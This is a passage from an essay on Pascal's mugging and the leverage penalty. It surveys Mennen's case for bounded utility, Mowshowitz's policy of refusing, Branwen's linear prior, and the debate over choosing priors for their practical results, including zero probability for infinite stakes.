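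Mennen seems right about this. The calculation takes one line, so limited computing power is a poor excuse for ignoring it. The defender would do better to accept the penalty's consequences and stay unconvinced even after the sky opens, as the original passer-by did.

### Mennen's case for bounded utility

Mennen thinks that neither the penalty nor any other argument about probability is the real reason people refuse to pay. The real reason is that they don't think 3↑↑↑3 lives are 3↑↑↑3 times as important as one. The choice between these two futures illustrates this:

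- Humanity certainly grows into a civilization of 10^100 people with long, happy lives.
- Humanity has a 10% chance of growing to 10^102 such people, and a 90% chance of dying out now.

The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the sure future. The gamble involves no tiny probabilities, so an argument about priors can't explain this choice. Mennen also reads Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying as a sign of bounded utility. By definition, someone has bounded utility if there is a chance of doing good so small that they wouldn't spend five dollars on it, no matter how much good it might do.

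That is true if a utility function is just a record of someone's choices. But someone could value every life equally and still refuse both gambles by rejecting the rule that maximizes expected value. Bounded utility also has problems, as the devil's trades showed.

Mennen also argues that the penalty wouldn't help an agent who valued every life equally. A Matrix Lord might approach one of 3↑↑↑3 copies of a person and kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay. Any given copy is extremely unlikely to be the one approached, but all the copies follow the same policy, so if the policy is to pay, one of them is certain to carry it out. With N copies, the penalty multiplies the stakes by 1/N, but choosing a policy for all of them multiplies the stakes by N, which cancels the penalty.

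Critics replied that an equally large universe in which ordinary swindlers approach some of the copies is far more probable. A policy of paying would then cost five dollars an enormous number of times. Mennen's follow-up, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, accepts this but adds a universe with (3↑↑↑3)^2 copies, where Matrix Lords approach 3↑↑↑3 of them. Paying is then better again, until someone adds an equally large universe of swindlers. Mennen compares this endless alternation to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which never settles on a value. The follow-up concludes that unlimited linear utility gives no answer about whether to pay.

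The dispute depends partly on how to reason about one's own existence. Suppose there is an equal chance that one or two people exist, and everyone who exists can bet on the number. Someone who cares about everyone's winnings should be willing to risk up to $2 to win $1 on there being two people, because two people collect if the bet wins and only one person pays if it loses. This matches the "self-indication assumption", which makes larger populations more probable in proportion to their size. Under this assumption, the chance that a mugger is honest is the expected number of people who meet honest muggers, divided by the expected number who meet any mugger. If the expected population is infinite, both numbers may be infinite, and the chance is then undefined.

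Mennen sees one way to save linear utility. If every universe's inhabitants share a fixed total of reality, as in Yudkowsky's multiverse, no mugger can control more than that total, so utility is bounded. But Mennen sees no strong evidence that such a total exists, and thinks it would be wrong to care less about some people because of a total we made up.

### Refusing as a policy

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the penalty for a different reason. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls it "a crude hack" and changes the decision rule instead. Mowshowitz thinks the stranger's chance of being a Matrix Lord is much higher than five in a googolplex, but he still wouldn't pay before the sky opens. Muggers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and they would carry bananas if people paid for those too. Paying for unsupported promises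 would likewise attract people who make them.

Mowshowitz would pay the mugger once the mugger opens the sky. Someone who can do that has no need to lie for five dollars, so paying would no longer encourage swindlers.

This explains well why real people should ignore such offers, but an agent with unbounded utility can't rely on it. One commenter on the essay points out that the harm from attracting swindlers is trivial compared with even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives. Mowshowitz answers that his decision also reflects what similar agents would do in other worlds, including the Matrix Lords' own, where the stakes may be just as large. That puts vast stakes on both sides, but it doesn't show that refusing has the higher expected utility.

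### Branwen's linear prior

Branwen proposes a prior that falls in inverse proportion to the promised reward, without counting people. If the probability falls more slowly than the reward rises, a mugger can always win by promising more. If it falls faster, a mugger can divide a large promise into a billion small ones, each of which looks credible enough to accept. Branwen concludes that only a linear prior avoids both problems. With this prior, the victim may start out too trusting but will learn from each broken promise, which limits the total loss.

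However, the mugger can get around a linear prior by splitting a large promise into small ones. Suppose a promise of R days has a probability of 1/(10R), so that every promise has an expected value of a tenth of a day. The victim refuses to give up ten days for a promise of 1,000 days, but will give up a hundredth of a day for a promise of one day. A thousand of these small deals take ten days from the victim and promise 1,000 in total, the same terms the victim refused. Yudkowsky's haggling customer exploited the same feature. To prevent this, the victim has to judge all the promises together.

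The learning argument fails for large promises too. A victim who assigns a probability of about 10^-18 to receiving a promised 10^18 days already expects the mugger to break the promise, so when that happens, Bayes's rule leaves the victim's beliefs almost unchanged. A mugger whose first offer is attractive enough could therefore repeat it until the victim has nothing left.

### Choosing a prior for its results

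Hanson's counting argument for the leverage penalty doesn't involve what anyone would have to pay. But Yudkowsky also favours the penalty because expected utility wouldn't converge without it, which is a reason about decisions. The objection to the speed prior, that probabilities shouldn't depend on what somebody wants, applies to this reason too. A utility function is meant to express what someone wants, so if it leads to choices they clearly don't want, it makes more sense to correct the function than the prior.

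*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends choosing a prior for the results it gives. It recommends assuming from the start that large influence is improbable in proportion to its size, whereas Karnofsky bases his prior on experience. People who make this assumption can still act on ordinary long shots. In a close election with N voters, for example, a vote has about a 1/N chance of changing a result that affects N people.

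The author admits that this looks like motivated reasoning, but argues that all learning rests on a similar assumption. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. Someone who began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely must still give the next toss an even chance of heads, because the two remaining sequences are equally likely. To learn anything, we have to assume that simple patterns are more probable. Experience can't justify that assumption without circularity, so we accept it out of necessity.

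A reader objected that usefulness alone doesn't justify Occam's razor, because we could also learn from a prior that favoured simplicity everywhere except for one pet hypothesis. The author had no good reply. The comparison is also weak because everybody who wants to learn needs something like Occam's razor, whatever their goals, while only people with unbounded utility need the extra penalty, and they could change their utility function instead.

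The author also questions whether probabilities mean anything apart from decisions. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, someone considers A more probable than B if they would rather win a prize when A happens than when B happens. On this view, a prior partly describes how someone chooses, so choosing one for its practical results is less strange. But Savage's axioms also imply that utility is bounded, so someone who wants to keep unbounded utility would have to weaken them, as Wakker did.

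Mennen raises a related problem about what a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 could mean. No bet with an ordinary prize could distinguish it from zero. A bet with a large enough prize could, but only for someone whose utility keeps rising in proportion to the prize at that scale, and Mennen disputes that utility does this.

The leverage penalty becomes absolute when the stakes are infinite. The forum post accepts this and gives zero probability to any scenario in which we could affect infinite utility. Kokotajlo notes that some philosophers, including Hájek and Smithson, have also defended giving up open-mindedness, but describes problems besides the inability to learn from evidence. The choice of what to exclude is likely to be arbitrary, so people who disagree about it will have no way to settle it. We would also have to rule out some current physical theories in advance, because they would let us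 eventually create infinitely many happy lives.

One reader of the forum post objected that we can't completely rule out powerful demons. The post's author replied that a probability of zero describes how the author intends to make decisions, and doesn't mean that such demons are inconceivable. But small-probability discounting serves the same purpose and still lets people respond to evidence. Another reader preferred it for this reason, and wouldn't want to keep ignoring infinite stakes once there was a good chance of affecting them.
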